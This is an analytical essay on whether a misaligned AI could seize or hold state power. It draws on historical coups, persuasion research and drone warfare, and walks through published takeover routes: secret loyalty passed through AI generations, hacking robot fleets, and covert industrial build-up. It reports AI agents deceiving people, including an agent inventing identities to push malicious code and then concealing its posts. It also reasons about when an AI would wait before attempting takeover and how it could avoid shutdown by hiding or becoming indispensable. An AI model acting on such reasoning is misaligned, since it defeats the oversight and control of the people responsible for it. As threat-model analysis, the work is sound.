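The rest of a coup happens at the speed of people and vehicles. Suppose plotters need ten hours to take a capital, and spend three deciding and communicating and seven driving to buildings, entering them and holding them. An AI that decided and communicated instantly would shorten the coup to seven hours, and no increase in the AI's speed could shorten it further. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a task can never save more time than that part took.

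Defenders would also gain from faster decisions. A government could use its own AI systems to detect unusual troop movements and contact loyal commanders, and it normally loses more time to confusion than the plotters do. If both sides used equally good systems, faster information might help the defence more, because the plotters' main advantage is that nobody else knows what is going on.

### What remote disruption could delay

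An AI with no troops would probably affect the outcome most by slowing the defenders. Recent models have successfully attacked simulated networks, so a more capable system might be able to disrupt the messages that commanders rely on. In Saigon, Diem's aides had to reach two divisions outside the city. If they had failed, help might have come hours later or not at all.

In the formula above, the rebels' chance of capturing a guarded leader rises from 33% to 50% if the average time before relief arrives doubles from 12 hours to 24. This assumes that rebels are at the palace trying to get in. If none are, C is infinite and the chance is zero, however long relief takes.

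An AI could try to imitate the effects of capturing a leader by disrupting his phones, broadcasting a fake resignation or making people doubt his real videos. But a leader who is still free can send messengers, deny that he has resigned and appear before a crowd.

Under Matthews's rules, even a leader surrounded by rebels is not a captive. A leader whose telephones have failed is in a much stronger position, because he can leave by car.

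The attacks of 11 September 2001 roughly illustrate how little a leader's isolation achieves by itself. President George W. Bush spent most of that day away from Washington and complained of poor communications aboard his plane. Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials kept working from a bunker under the White House, and the president addressed the nation that evening. The attackers had no means of taking over the government while he was away.

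Disruption would be least effective against a presidential guard, which lives beside the leader and can hear the shooting. The guard's separation from the army would also protect it, because an AI working inside the defence ministry would not automatically have access to a force that took its orders from the president's office. A government would remove this protection if it put the same AI system in charge of communications for both forces.

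### Whether capture would be enough

Capturing the leader also achieves less in some countries than in others. In an autocracy, the ruler may be the only thing holding his government together. In the United States, the vice president and seventeen other officials are in a fixed line to replace a president who can't serve, so plotters who held the president would face a lawful successor within hours. De Bruin cautions that her book covers countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and the same caution probably applies to Matthews's 84%.

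A misaligned AI might not need to hurry. A colonel has to act quickly once his troops are on the road because everyone can see them. An AI that made no visible move could take months, as many leaders do when they extend their own terms through parliaments and courts, but its developers would have those months to read its logs. It would have to act quickly only once it did something that nobody could mistake for ordinary work.

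A misaligned AI could plan quickly on its own, and it could probably delay the defence for some hours. To detain a leader, it would also need people or armed machines that it had first won over or taken control of. The capture of President Bazoum of Niger suggests that the easiest people to use are the leader's own guards. To use them, an AI would need a commander like Tchiani, who led the troops guarding Bazoum and had his own reason to turn on him.

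## Armed force without human plotters

An AI with no human co-conspirator would have nobody like General Tchiani, who knew why his guards were detaining President Bazoum. It would have to get armed force from people it had deceived, people it had paid, or machines. Plotters have often deceived soldiers, but the deception usually lasted only hours and depended on officers who knew the truth. Anonymous recruiters have paid strangers to commit arson and murder, but those acts fall far short of holding a capital. Machines could eventually replace both deceived and paid people, but they still need many people to run them.

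### Soldiers who thought it was an exercise

In Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, officers sent out soldiers who seem not to have known they were part of a coup. According to a newspaper report relayed in *Turkish soldiers deny involvement in coup plot, told it was a 'drill'* (Chappell, 2016), soldiers at Istanbul's Atatürk Airport told investigators they thought they were on a drill until people began climbing onto their tanks. Commanders reportedly also told students from a military high school that it was a drill, and the students then seized the weapons of officers at a police station. Ten people died in the fight that followed.

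Defendants facing life in prison had a strong motive to say this. Daily Sabah's *Pro coup troops copycat testimony angers judge* (2017) describes a judge losing patience with many near-identical accounts. The newspaper, which supports the government, reports that almost all the defendants in the country's coup trials blamed their superiors. The superiors in turn blamed orders from an army headquarters that the plotters had taken over. The accounts may be so similar because the men agreed on a defence, or because they had been told the same lie.

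Turkey's Court of Appeals later accepted that officers had deceived some of the conscripts, including 14 sent to the state broadcaster. Armutçu's *High court overturns life sentences handed to conscripts in coup trial* reports the court's finding that the officers armed the 14 under the pretext of a night drill, cut their internet access and banned mobile phones. Once the conscripts understood what was happening, they refused to shoot at civilians and security forces.

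In another case the court concluded that 101 of 116 air force cadets had known nothing about the coup, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Military cadets did not know a coup attempt was unfolding*. The cadets said their superiors had told them there was a terrorist attack. The court could not establish whether the other 15 knew. They had fired into the air and made police officers lie on the ground, and the court sentenced each of them to 20 years. The Center, a rights group run by Turkish exiles, sympathises with the cadets, but the Turkish court had no obvious reason to favour them.

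One cadet's account in Small Wars Journal shows how soldiers can dismiss warning signs when they are told they are on a drill. He noticed boxes of ammunition beside the buses and a helicopter overhead, but the announcement of an exercise "made everything meaningful in my mind". He was sorry when the buses filled up before he could board. Real exercises also involve live weapons and odd hours, so a soldier who questioned every strange order would often get in the way in peacetime.

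The German conspirators of July 1944 used Valkyrie, an existing emergency plan for calling out troops inside Germany. According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum, their first teleprinter message falsely announced that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders was exploiting the situation to seize power. Soldiers who obeyed would have thought they were stopping a coup. The conspirators sent some of the orders in the name of General Friedrich Fromm, who had refused to join the plot.

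In the usual account, Major Otto Remer of the Berlin guard battalion went to arrest the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. The battalion then turned on the plotters. Lancaster University's *CWD Honorary Researcher Publishes Article on Hitler Assassination Plot* says that the historian Winfried Heinemann has overturned the belief that Remer's battalion put down the attempt, a belief that suited Nazi propaganda. The plotters' lie could not have lasted long, whoever stopped the coup, because it depended on Hitler being dead. The attempt lasted under twelve hours.

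An excuse can also stop working once it has been used. According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, a weak source, the conspirators lost three crucial hours that day partly because they could not pass Valkyrie off as an exercise a second time. In Ghana, an authorised exercise worked as cover for plotters twice in fourteen months, though different officers used it each time.

South Korea's case is less certain. Park's *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat* reports an opposition lawmaker's claim that special forces went on alert for a "serious situation regarding North Korea" hours before President Yoon declared martial law. The Korea Times' *Special forces unit chief says his soldiers are victims* (2024) quotes Colonel Kim Hyun-tae as saying that the defence minister had used Kim's soldiers. Both the lawmaker and Kim had reasons to blame people higher up. According to the Council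 on Foreign Relations, soldiers at the Assembly backed down when legislators told them that the Assembly had voted to end martial law.

| Case | What soldiers heard | How long the belief probably lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1966 | They were on a test exercise | About 24 hours | Their officers turned the exercise into the coup, as planned |
| Germany, 1944 | Hitler was dead and party leaders were seizing power | Hours | News that Hitler was alive |
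| Turkey, 2016 | They were on a drill, or responding to terrorists | Hours | Crowds, and orders to shoot |
| South Korea, 2024 | North Korea was a threat (alleged) | Until they reached the Assembly, at most | The sight of their own parliament |

The deception lasted longest when the soldiers spent a day on the road with nobody to contradict their officers. In the other cases, it ended when the soldiers came into contact with the target or its defenders. In Ghana, the soldiers carried on after learning the truth because the deception had already brought them to Accra, the capital, under commanders they were used to obeying.

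Phones have made it harder to keep soldiers deceived. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 1% chance per hour of learning the truth from his phone and telling the others. The chance that the whole unit is still deceived after three hours is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The officers in Istanbul presumably banned phones for this reason, and they had to be there in person to do it.

Later recruits can also learn from a failed deception. After the coup attempt, the Turkish authorities expelled 16,409 cadets from their academies, and courts sentenced 355 of them to life in prison, though appeal judges later overturned some of the sentences, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Cadets today have good reason to ask who ordered an unexplained night drill.

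### Deceiving the officer as well

In all these cases a human plotter was in the chain of command, usually close to the troops. He could take away their phones, answer their questions and decide what to do when they stopped believing the cover story. An AI without human co-conspirators would have to deceive the officer in that position as well. An officer is harder to fool than a conscript because he knows other officers and can check an order with them, and when he discovers the truth he can turn the whole unit back.

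Valkyrie is the closest precedent for an AI because its orders reached distant units as text. An AI that could write convincing orders would still need an emergency plan that officers were ready to follow and a story that nobody could quickly disprove. In 1944, real generals sent the messages, but one phone call could still show that their story was false.

People are also less willing to hurt somebody when the authority ordering it is not in the room. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a stranger what appeared to be painful electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 went to the highest level. When he gave instructions by telephone, 9 of 40 did, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. Critics doubt that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real, but that doubt applies to both versions.

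Soldiers who have been told a false story will travel, block roads and surround buildings. Some will use force, as the students at the Istanbul police station seem to have done. Many stop once an order can no longer have an innocent explanation, which is when their obedience matters most to a coup.

### What AI has persuaded people to do

An AI might instead try to persuade people openly. The best evidence on its ability to do so is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about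 something non-political.

The researchers sought strong human opponents. They selected the best of 1,154 ordinary people through a four-round tournament. They also hired champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
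| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

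The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

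The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. This decay would matter little on the night of a coup, but it would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted supporters it could call on a year later.

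Persuading people in these experiments was very different from getting anybody to use force. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and the most any of them could lose was a pound. A soldier who joins a coup may lose his life, and an argument can change his mind about a policy without reducing that risk. Fast, fact-filled text is also poorly suited to his decision, which depends on what his commander and the next battalion are doing.

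An AI could compensate by talking to far more people than any colonel could. If one soldier in 1,000 would join a coup after such a conversation, the AI would have to approach about 100,000 soldiers to find 100 recruits. If only one in 1,000 of those who refused reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 100 reports. Approaching so many soldiers would therefore make the plot hard to keep secret, even with no human plotters to betray the AI.

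### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI tried to pressure a real person on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access. In 10 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

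In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files directly to people, hoping they would run them.

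The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute found no real harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, without a reliable technical barrier as backup.

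Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident is evidence that models can deceive people unprompted. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute is also unsure how far the agent believed the people were real.

The agent asked for little. Approving code takes a click, looks like ordinary work and carries little risk for the person who does it. The maintainer also had time to read the code before approving it. A person whom an AI asked to arrest a minister would have far stronger reasons to check. But the maintainer was probably more suspicious than most people, since his job was to review strangers' code, and an agent that approached a thousand less careful people might well have fooled some of them.

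### Paying strangers

An AI could also pay people to help without telling them why. In a safety test that OpenAI described in March 2023, researchers helped GPT-4 contact a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve an image puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened so that AI agents could hire people for physical errands. Journalists who tried it found many people offering to work but few real jobs, and a good share of those were publicity for AI companies.

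The evidence on serious crimes comes from human recruiters who pay people they never meet. An AI could do much of this work, because it consists of messages and payments. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had been in touch with the Russian mercenary group Wagner over Telegram. One of the arsonists filmed the fire on his phone. Police found the group within weeks, and a court later sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

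In Ukraine, recruiters working for Russia have offered teenagers money over messaging apps to plant bombs. In March 2025 a bomb went off in Ivano-Frankivsk while two teenagers were carrying it, killing one and maiming the other. Ukraine's security service said their handlers had set it off remotely. The service has set up a chatbot for reporting such offers, and people are more likely to report them when recruiters kill their own recruits.

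Deceived people have also killed. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said the men who paid them had told them it was a prank for a television show. The men had rehearsed it with them in person. In April 2023 Daria Trepova handed a statuette to a pro-war Russian blogger in a St Petersburg café, and it exploded and killed him. She told the court that people she knew online had led her to believe it held a listening device. Police arrested Trepova within a day and the women in Kuala Lumpur within days.

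So a remote handler can get someone to commit one act of violence without understanding it, but each of these people was useful only once, for a few minutes. A coup needs people who stay at their posts for days, obey new orders as things change and keep going after they realise what they are doing. Plotters usually hide the purpose by giving each person a small part of the task, which leaves nobody on the ground who can adjust the plan when, for example, a gate is locked.

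Mercenaries come closer to what a coup needs. In March 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested some 70 men whose plane had stopped in Harare to collect weapons on the way to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea. Many of them said they had been hired to guard mines in Congo. In December 2017 Equatorial Guinea's security forces stopped another group of foreign mercenaries near the border, and Cameroon arrested 38 armed men on its side. In both cases the problem was moving dozens of armed foreigners across borders unnoticed.

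Mercenaries can kill a head of state without gaining control of the government, as happened in Haiti. In July 2021, about two dozen men, mostly retired Colombian soldiers working for a Florida security company, killed President Jovenel Moïse in his bedroom. Some of their families said the men had gone to Haiti to work as bodyguards. Police caught or killed most of them within days, and none of them controlled a ministry. The group was about as large as some that have carried out successful coups, but no army unit had any reason to follow it.

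### Drones, ground robots and humanoids

Armies now own far more drones and robots than any coup has needed soldiers. Ukraine's government says that the country's factories made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and that it planned to buy more than 4 million in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the factories made 1,000 drones about every four hours. The government also planned to send about 15,000 ground robots to its forces in 2025, mostly to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. These figures are a wartime government's own claims, and output has probably grown since.

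Humanoid robots are much rarer and less useful to an army. Market analysts estimate that about 13,000 to 16,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese companies. Buyers have used them mainly for research, display and factory trials, and a charge typically lasts a few hours. Shipments may have doubled or tripled in 2026, but the robots are spread across thousands of laboratories and showrooms, and very few could reliably handle a weapon or open a locked door.

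Cost may not limit the use of humanoid robots for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that one costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that the robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks.

Most military drones still have a human pilot. Because jamming often cuts the radio link, many newer models can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres once the pilot has chosen a target. This takes much narrower abilities than deciding whom to stop at a roadblock. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry in the first wave, but operators steered the machines remotely.

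Small attack drones also need people to operate them. A front-line crew usually includes a pilot, a navigator and someone to fit the explosives, and each drone flies only once. Bigger drones can need far more people. Around 2011 the US Air Force needed roughly 170 people to keep a single Predator in the air around the clock.

Suppose an AI wanted to keep one armed drone over each of ten government buildings, and each battery lasted 30 minutes. The drones would make 480 flights a day. If a person needed ten minutes to swap the battery and check the weapon for each flight, the work would take 80 hours a day, or ten people working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 soldiers that small coups have used, but the AI would still depend on ten people who would see what the drones were doing, and any of them could refuse to continue.

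Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is the best example of what machines can do with few people nearby. Lorries carried 117 drones close to the bases, hidden in wooden cabins, and the drones flew out through the cabins' roofs. According to Russian reports, the drivers did not know what they were carrying. An AI could conceivably fill some of the other roles, but the operation took a state intelligence service 18 months, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The drones destroyed aircraft but did not capture any buildings.

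The main difference between a drone fleet and a rebel battalion is that soldiers can search a building, hold a minister without hurting him, guard a studio and let the right people through a gate. Most successful coups involve little killing because troops are present and few people want to fight them. A drone can keep people out of a square or kill someone in it, but it can't arrest anyone or make officials return to their desks.

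### Four routes to an automated force

Forethought considers a future in which robots and drones can replace soldiers completely, so these limits no longer apply. It describes four ways human plotters could gain such a force.

| Route | What must already exist | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Autonomous weapons throughout the armed forces that put one leader's orders above the law | Enough influence over how the military designs and buys them |
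| Secret loyalty | Autonomous weapons designed by AI that secretly serves someone else | AI able to hide a loyalty through every audit and pass it on to later systems |
| Hacking | Many autonomous weapons, ideally with shared flaws | Skill at hacking far beyond the defenders' |
| Secret build-up | No military robots in service, but a large automated industry | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers |

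All the routes assume superhuman AI, as does the paper's wider argument. The paper concluded in April 2025 that existing military systems were not autonomous or common enough for hacking to enable a coup. That is probably still true, because today's drones need people to pilot and load them.

Armies could end up buying weapons that obey one person, even though they are careful about chains of command. Besides competition between armies, *AI-Enabled Coups* points to war scares, which could rush the decision, and to heads of state, who as legal commanders-in-chief have a respectable reason to ask for obedience. It is also hard to write instructions for a robot to refuse illegal orders. The robot would have to judge what is illegal in a crisis, often with less information than a soldier would have, and officers may not trust it to do so. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it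 might be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president.

Robots openly loyal to a human leader would help a misaligned AI less than they would help the leader, because they would obey him. The AI would have to give orders in his name, and robots might detect forged orders more reliably than soldiers if their designers required proof of who sent each one. But once they accepted a false order, they might carry it out without the reluctance that soldiers can show, as when one young soldier in the South Korean parliament bowed in apology.

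Of the coup scenarios in the paper, secret loyalty needs the least change to apply to a misaligned AI. In the paper's version, the head of an AI company tells his systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on until it reaches weapons that the army buys. An AI that did most of a company's research could pass on its own aims in the same way without any human asking it to. The paper notes the close resemblance but treats the AI's version as a separate danger, since nobody would have intended it. The AI would still have to get past the company's tests without an executive's help.

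Hacking requires no loyalty. Armies might buy most of their robots from designers who used the same AI company's systems, and those systems might reuse the same software in many weapons. One flaw could then let an attacker into thousands of machines, to disable some and command the rest. Buying from several independent suppliers, which the paper recommends, would weaken both this route and the one through secret loyalty. Defenders could also use advanced AI to find the flaws first, so the paper argues that the danger depends on the attacker having much better AI than anyone else.

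The secret build-up sounds the most like science fiction, and the paper describes building a private army directly as a riskier and less plausible course for a company chief. Its greater concern is a company that becomes dominant in ordinary industry and later converts its factories. A misaligned AI would need that company's owners, suppliers and regulators to leave it in charge of the factories for years. Mines, power lines and test ranges are hard to hide, even if few people work there.

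Davidson told AXRP that a secretly loyal 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The design of that 90% therefore matters a great deal. Robots that stopped and waited for instructions would act like military units that stay out of a coup, which is safe only if no robots are disloyal. Robots that defended the lawful government would need a reliable way to recognise it.

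Forethought cites three coups from De Bruin's book as evidence that a small force can be enough: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana in 1981. Gabon is a poor example, because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within days in February 1964. Ghana's ten soldiers were acting for Jerry Rawlings, a former head of state with a large following in the ranks. Such small groups won because other soldiers were willing to accept the people behind them, and ten robots acting for an unknown AI would have no such following.

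A misaligned AI therefore can't yet supply its own armed force, and its best chance of doing so later depends on decisions that governments and companies have not yet made. A better guide to how close an AI is to having such a force is how many people are still needed to arm, launch and repair each machine, and whether any of them can stop it. The number of drones is less useful, since armies already have plenty.

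## Holding the state, and whether an AI would need to

Plotters who have taken a capital still need thousands of people to collect taxes, pay salaries and enforce laws if they are to rule the country. Most lists of coups contain little evidence about this stage, because they count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days or a month. An AI that seized power would also need people to do this work, unless machines could do it or the AI did not want to govern.

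### What must follow the first week

After a coup, the new government needs officials to carry out its orders, banks to release money so it can pay its soldiers, police to enforce its decrees, and judges to treat those decrees as law. In 2000 Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted General Pervez Musharraf's coup of the previous year as a necessity and gave him three years to hold elections. Foreign governments decide whether to recognise the new rulers and whether to let them control the country's overseas reserves.

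Most of these people only need to turn up for work, whether or not they like the new government, and many do so because they expect everyone else to. Officers face much the same choice on the night of a coup, but they may have to choose within hours, while a tax official can work slowly for months and see what happens.

Many coup leaders who survive the first months later lose power by force. Qi followed 154 leaders who came to power through coups and lasted at least 180 days. They stayed in office for about 6.6 years on average. After five years 61 were still in office, and after ten years 32 were. Some of the others had left voluntarily or died naturally.

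| How the leader took or kept office | Leaders in Qi's model | Forced out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By regular means | 1,506 | 195 | 13% |
| By illegally extending his own rule | 58 | 20 | 34% |
| Through a coup | 152 | 75 | 49% |

These figures leave out leaders who fell between the first week and the sixth month, when a new ruler is probably most exposed. The true share of coup leaders who were later forced out is therefore higher than 49%.

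Qi doubts that the coup itself shortens a leader's time in office. In a simple model, a leader installed by a coup was 1.77 times as likely to be forced out at any given time as one who took office normally. When Qi accounted for yearly changes in the economy, political violence and type of government, the ratio fell to 1.26 and was no longer statistically significant. Leaders of military governments were 3.17 times as likely to be forced out as leaders of dominant-party governments. But coups often create military governments, so a model that controls for the type of government may miss much of the harm a coup does to its leader's chances of staying in office.

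### Civilian support

The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* covers 242 successful military coups since 1950. In 189 of them (78%), civilians helped start or consolidate the coup. In most of the other 53, members of a junta replaced their own leader. In the past two decades, nearly every successful coup has had some civilian support.

Civilians can start a coup by protesting until the army steps in, as members of Sudan's transitional government did in 2021, or by bribing officers. They can consolidate one by marching for the junta, joining its ministries or taking up arms. When neighbouring states threatened to invade Niger after its 2023 coup, thousands of people enlisted in a militia to defend the new rulers.

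The data cover only successful coups, so they can't show whether civilian support helps coups succeed. If 78% of failed attempts had civilian support too, support would make no difference to the outcome. Support is also partly a result of success, since politicians who would never have joined a plot may accept a ministry from the winners. The 78% figure is better evidence that soldiers seldom rule alone. Even an army that can take the palace unaided usually works with civilians afterwards.

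### Berlin, March 1920

In the Kapp Putsch, plotters took the German capital but then could not get people to work for them. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, opposed the army cuts that the Treaty of Versailles required. On 13 March 1920 he sent a naval brigade into the city and made Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor. All but one of the generals the defence minister consulted advised against fighting the brigade. The president and most of the cabinet escaped to organise resistance from elsewhere.

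*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht 1966) recounts the morning of the putsch, when Brecht was an official at the Chancellery. He remembered how unconvincing the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades then asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps.

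The new government met similar refusals elsewhere, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College:

- Kapp couldn't publish his manifesto, because the press office claimed that it had no typists or typewriters.
- Printers throughout Berlin walked out within an hour of soldiers occupying two newspapers that supported the old government.
- Authorised officials at the state bank would not sign for the money Kapp needed. When he sent representatives to take it by force, they refused to become "official bank robbers".
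- Telegraph clerks ignored his orders.

The trade unions and the Social Democrats in the cabinet called a general strike. More than 12 million people stopped work over three days, according to German History in Documents and Images, and by 15 March Berlin had no electricity, gas or running water. The next day Britain said it would not recognise the new government, and that night a Berlin battalion arrested its officers and sided with the old government. On 17 March the city's Security Police, who had gone along with the coup, demanded that Kapp resign, and he did so that day, less than five days after taking office.

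Brecht attributed Kapp's failure equally to the shallowness of the whole venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials. He was one of those officials, so he may have overstated their role. Officials in the eastern provinces accepted Kapp, and many senior officials elsewhere waited to see who would win. The strike and the officials' refusals happened in the same few days, so nobody can tell whether either alone would have been enough to defeat him.

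Brecht also explained why the ministries that defied Kapp served Hitler thirteen years later. In 1933 the constitutional president had appointed the new chancellor, whereas Kapp had acted against the president. Brecht wrote that most ministry officials supported the president in both cases. If he was right, officials are much more likely to refuse a usurper than a ruler who appears to have taken office lawfully. An AI that worked through a lawfully appointed minister might never face a refusal like Brecht's.

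### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's generals met even longer resistance and survived it. On 1 February 2021 the army, under General Min Aung Hlaing, detained the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi. Within days doctors, teachers, railway staff and bank employees began to strike, and many bank branches closed for weeks. The new rulers reportedly tried to withdraw about $1 billion of the country's money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but American officials blocked the transfer. By May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 teachers for joining the protests.

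Kapp and Lüttwitz had threatened strikers with death, but they were unwilling to turn the army on the people of Berlin and doubted that the troops would obey. Myanmar's army killed hundreds of protesters in the three months after its coup, and most of its soldiers obeyed. It also had its own companies and political party, and long experience of running the country. It could do without many of the officials who left, as long as it accepted worse schools and hospitals.

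But Myanmar's army lost control of much of the country. Its opponents formed a rival government and new armed groups, which fought alongside ethnic armies that had resisted the state for decades. In late 2024 the BBC estimated that the army fully controlled only about a fifth of Myanmar's territory, though it held the biggest cities. The army has since retaken some towns, helped by conscription and by Chinese pressure on rebel groups. From December 2025 it held elections without the party that had won the previous elections.

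This coup succeeded on 8 February 2021 under the seven-day rule, and the country is still at war more than five years later. Strikes and refusals can defeat plotters who are unwilling to kill. But an army that is willing to shoot, which an AI does not have, can hold a capital for years without the consent of the people who run the city.

### What follows a failed coup

In dictatorships, a leader who survives a coup attempt often ends up with more power. Muammar al-Gaddafi governed Libya after 1969 with a council of twelve officers. Some of them joined a failed coup against him in 1975. He reduced the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and filled sensitive security posts with members of his tribe and later his family.

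The pattern holds more widely. Political scientists score dictatorships from 0 to 1 by how much the leader personally controls the security forces, the ruling party and senior appointments. The average score rises by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the leader survives one. Scores tend to fall slightly in the three years before an attempt, which suggests that these leaders did not provoke the coups by grabbing power. The effect of surviving an attempt is weaker in the long run than in the first two years.

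A failed coup helps the leader because it exposes his enemies and makes the threat of another coup less credible for a while. Officers who stayed loyal may also accept his new powers, because they have just seen that a rival faction could have removed them too. Thyne and Powell have argued that a leader who survives a coup may instead share power, to remove the grievances behind it.

### What a failed AI attempt would trigger

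A ruler who survives a coup attempt can purge one faction and keep trusting the others. If an AI tried to seize a state and failed, its developer might withdraw every copy, and people would have reason to distrust other models trained in similar ways. Governments would probably also remove AI systems from ministries and armies, even if this caused serious disruption.

A president who survived such an attempt might use it to expand his power, as Gaddafi did. He could claim emergency control over AI companies and data centres and keep it after the danger had passed. Few people would want to argue against him in the first weeks. A failed AI takeover could make it easier for a human to seize power illegally, especially if the president became the only person with access to advanced AI.

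But people would react this strongly only if they recognised the event as an attempt to take power. In 2026 OpenAI's staff saw its agents misusing a software store several times before they understood how much the agents were cooperating. An early, clumsy attempt to gain power might look like a malfunction, and the developer might repair the fault and carry on.

Under the threshold formula, an AI whose position is improving has a reason to wait, and this likely reaction strengthens that reason. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success now, expects a 60% chance next year, and would get no second try if it failed. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait unless it thinks the risk that its developers will replace or expose it in the meantime is more than 50%.

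A year without an AI trying to seize power would be weak evidence that no AI wants it. The first attempts would probably come from systems that expected their developers to replace them soon, or that overrated their chances. These attempts would be more likely to fail, and people could learn a lot from them. An AI that waited would be more dangerous because it would give people no warning.

### Whether AI could do the officials' work

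Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect sufficiently advanced AI to replace the people on whom rulers depend. If they are right, a refusal like the one in Berlin would matter much less. Whether an AI could supply what Kapp lacked is a useful test of how far it could manage without officials.

| What Kapp lacked | Who withheld it | Could an AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A manifesto in print | Press staff and printers | Yes, it could write and publish one in minutes |
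| Official stamps | Brecht | Perhaps, by using digital signatures until officials cancelled them |
| Money | Authorised bank officials | Only if it controlled the bank's systems and other banks accepted the payments |
| Electricity, gas and trains | Striking workers | Not without machines to do the physical work |
| Obedient soldiers and police | A mutinous battalion and the Security Police | Not without armed machines or commanders on its side |
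| Foreign recognition | Britain | No |

The office work is the easiest part to replace. An AI could draft decrees, answer letters and calculate taxes with far fewer people than a ministry needs today. Getting other people to accept its work as valid is harder. A bank official's signature released money in 1920 because people accepted that he had the right to sign. A foreign bank could refuse even a well-written payment order from an AI if it doubted that the order came from the lawful government.

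Governments could weaken this protection themselves by replacing officials with AI to save money, because there would then be no staff at the bank to refuse a later usurper. Automating Seoul's air-control staff would likewise have removed an obstacle to Yoon.

### An AI that does not want to govern

A misaligned AI might not want to rule. If its goal were to keep working on some task, it would mainly need people not to stop it. It could leave the president, the courts and the police in place as long as nobody shut down the computers it ran on, and the public would then see no new ruler to strike against.

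An AI could avoid being removed, without taking over the state, by hiding, by becoming too useful to remove or by threatening anyone who tried. Becoming useful is the most ordinary of these, since organisations often keep software they dislike because replacing it would be expensive. Coups are a poor guide to how hard this would be, because people who stage coups are trying to replace the government, while an AI seeking only to avoid removal could leave it in power.

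But the modest aim could grow, because to be permanently safe the AI would have to prevent any future government, in any country with the means, from deciding to turn it off. That may be a larger task than holding one state for a week. An AI that needed only a few months to finish something would have a much easier time.

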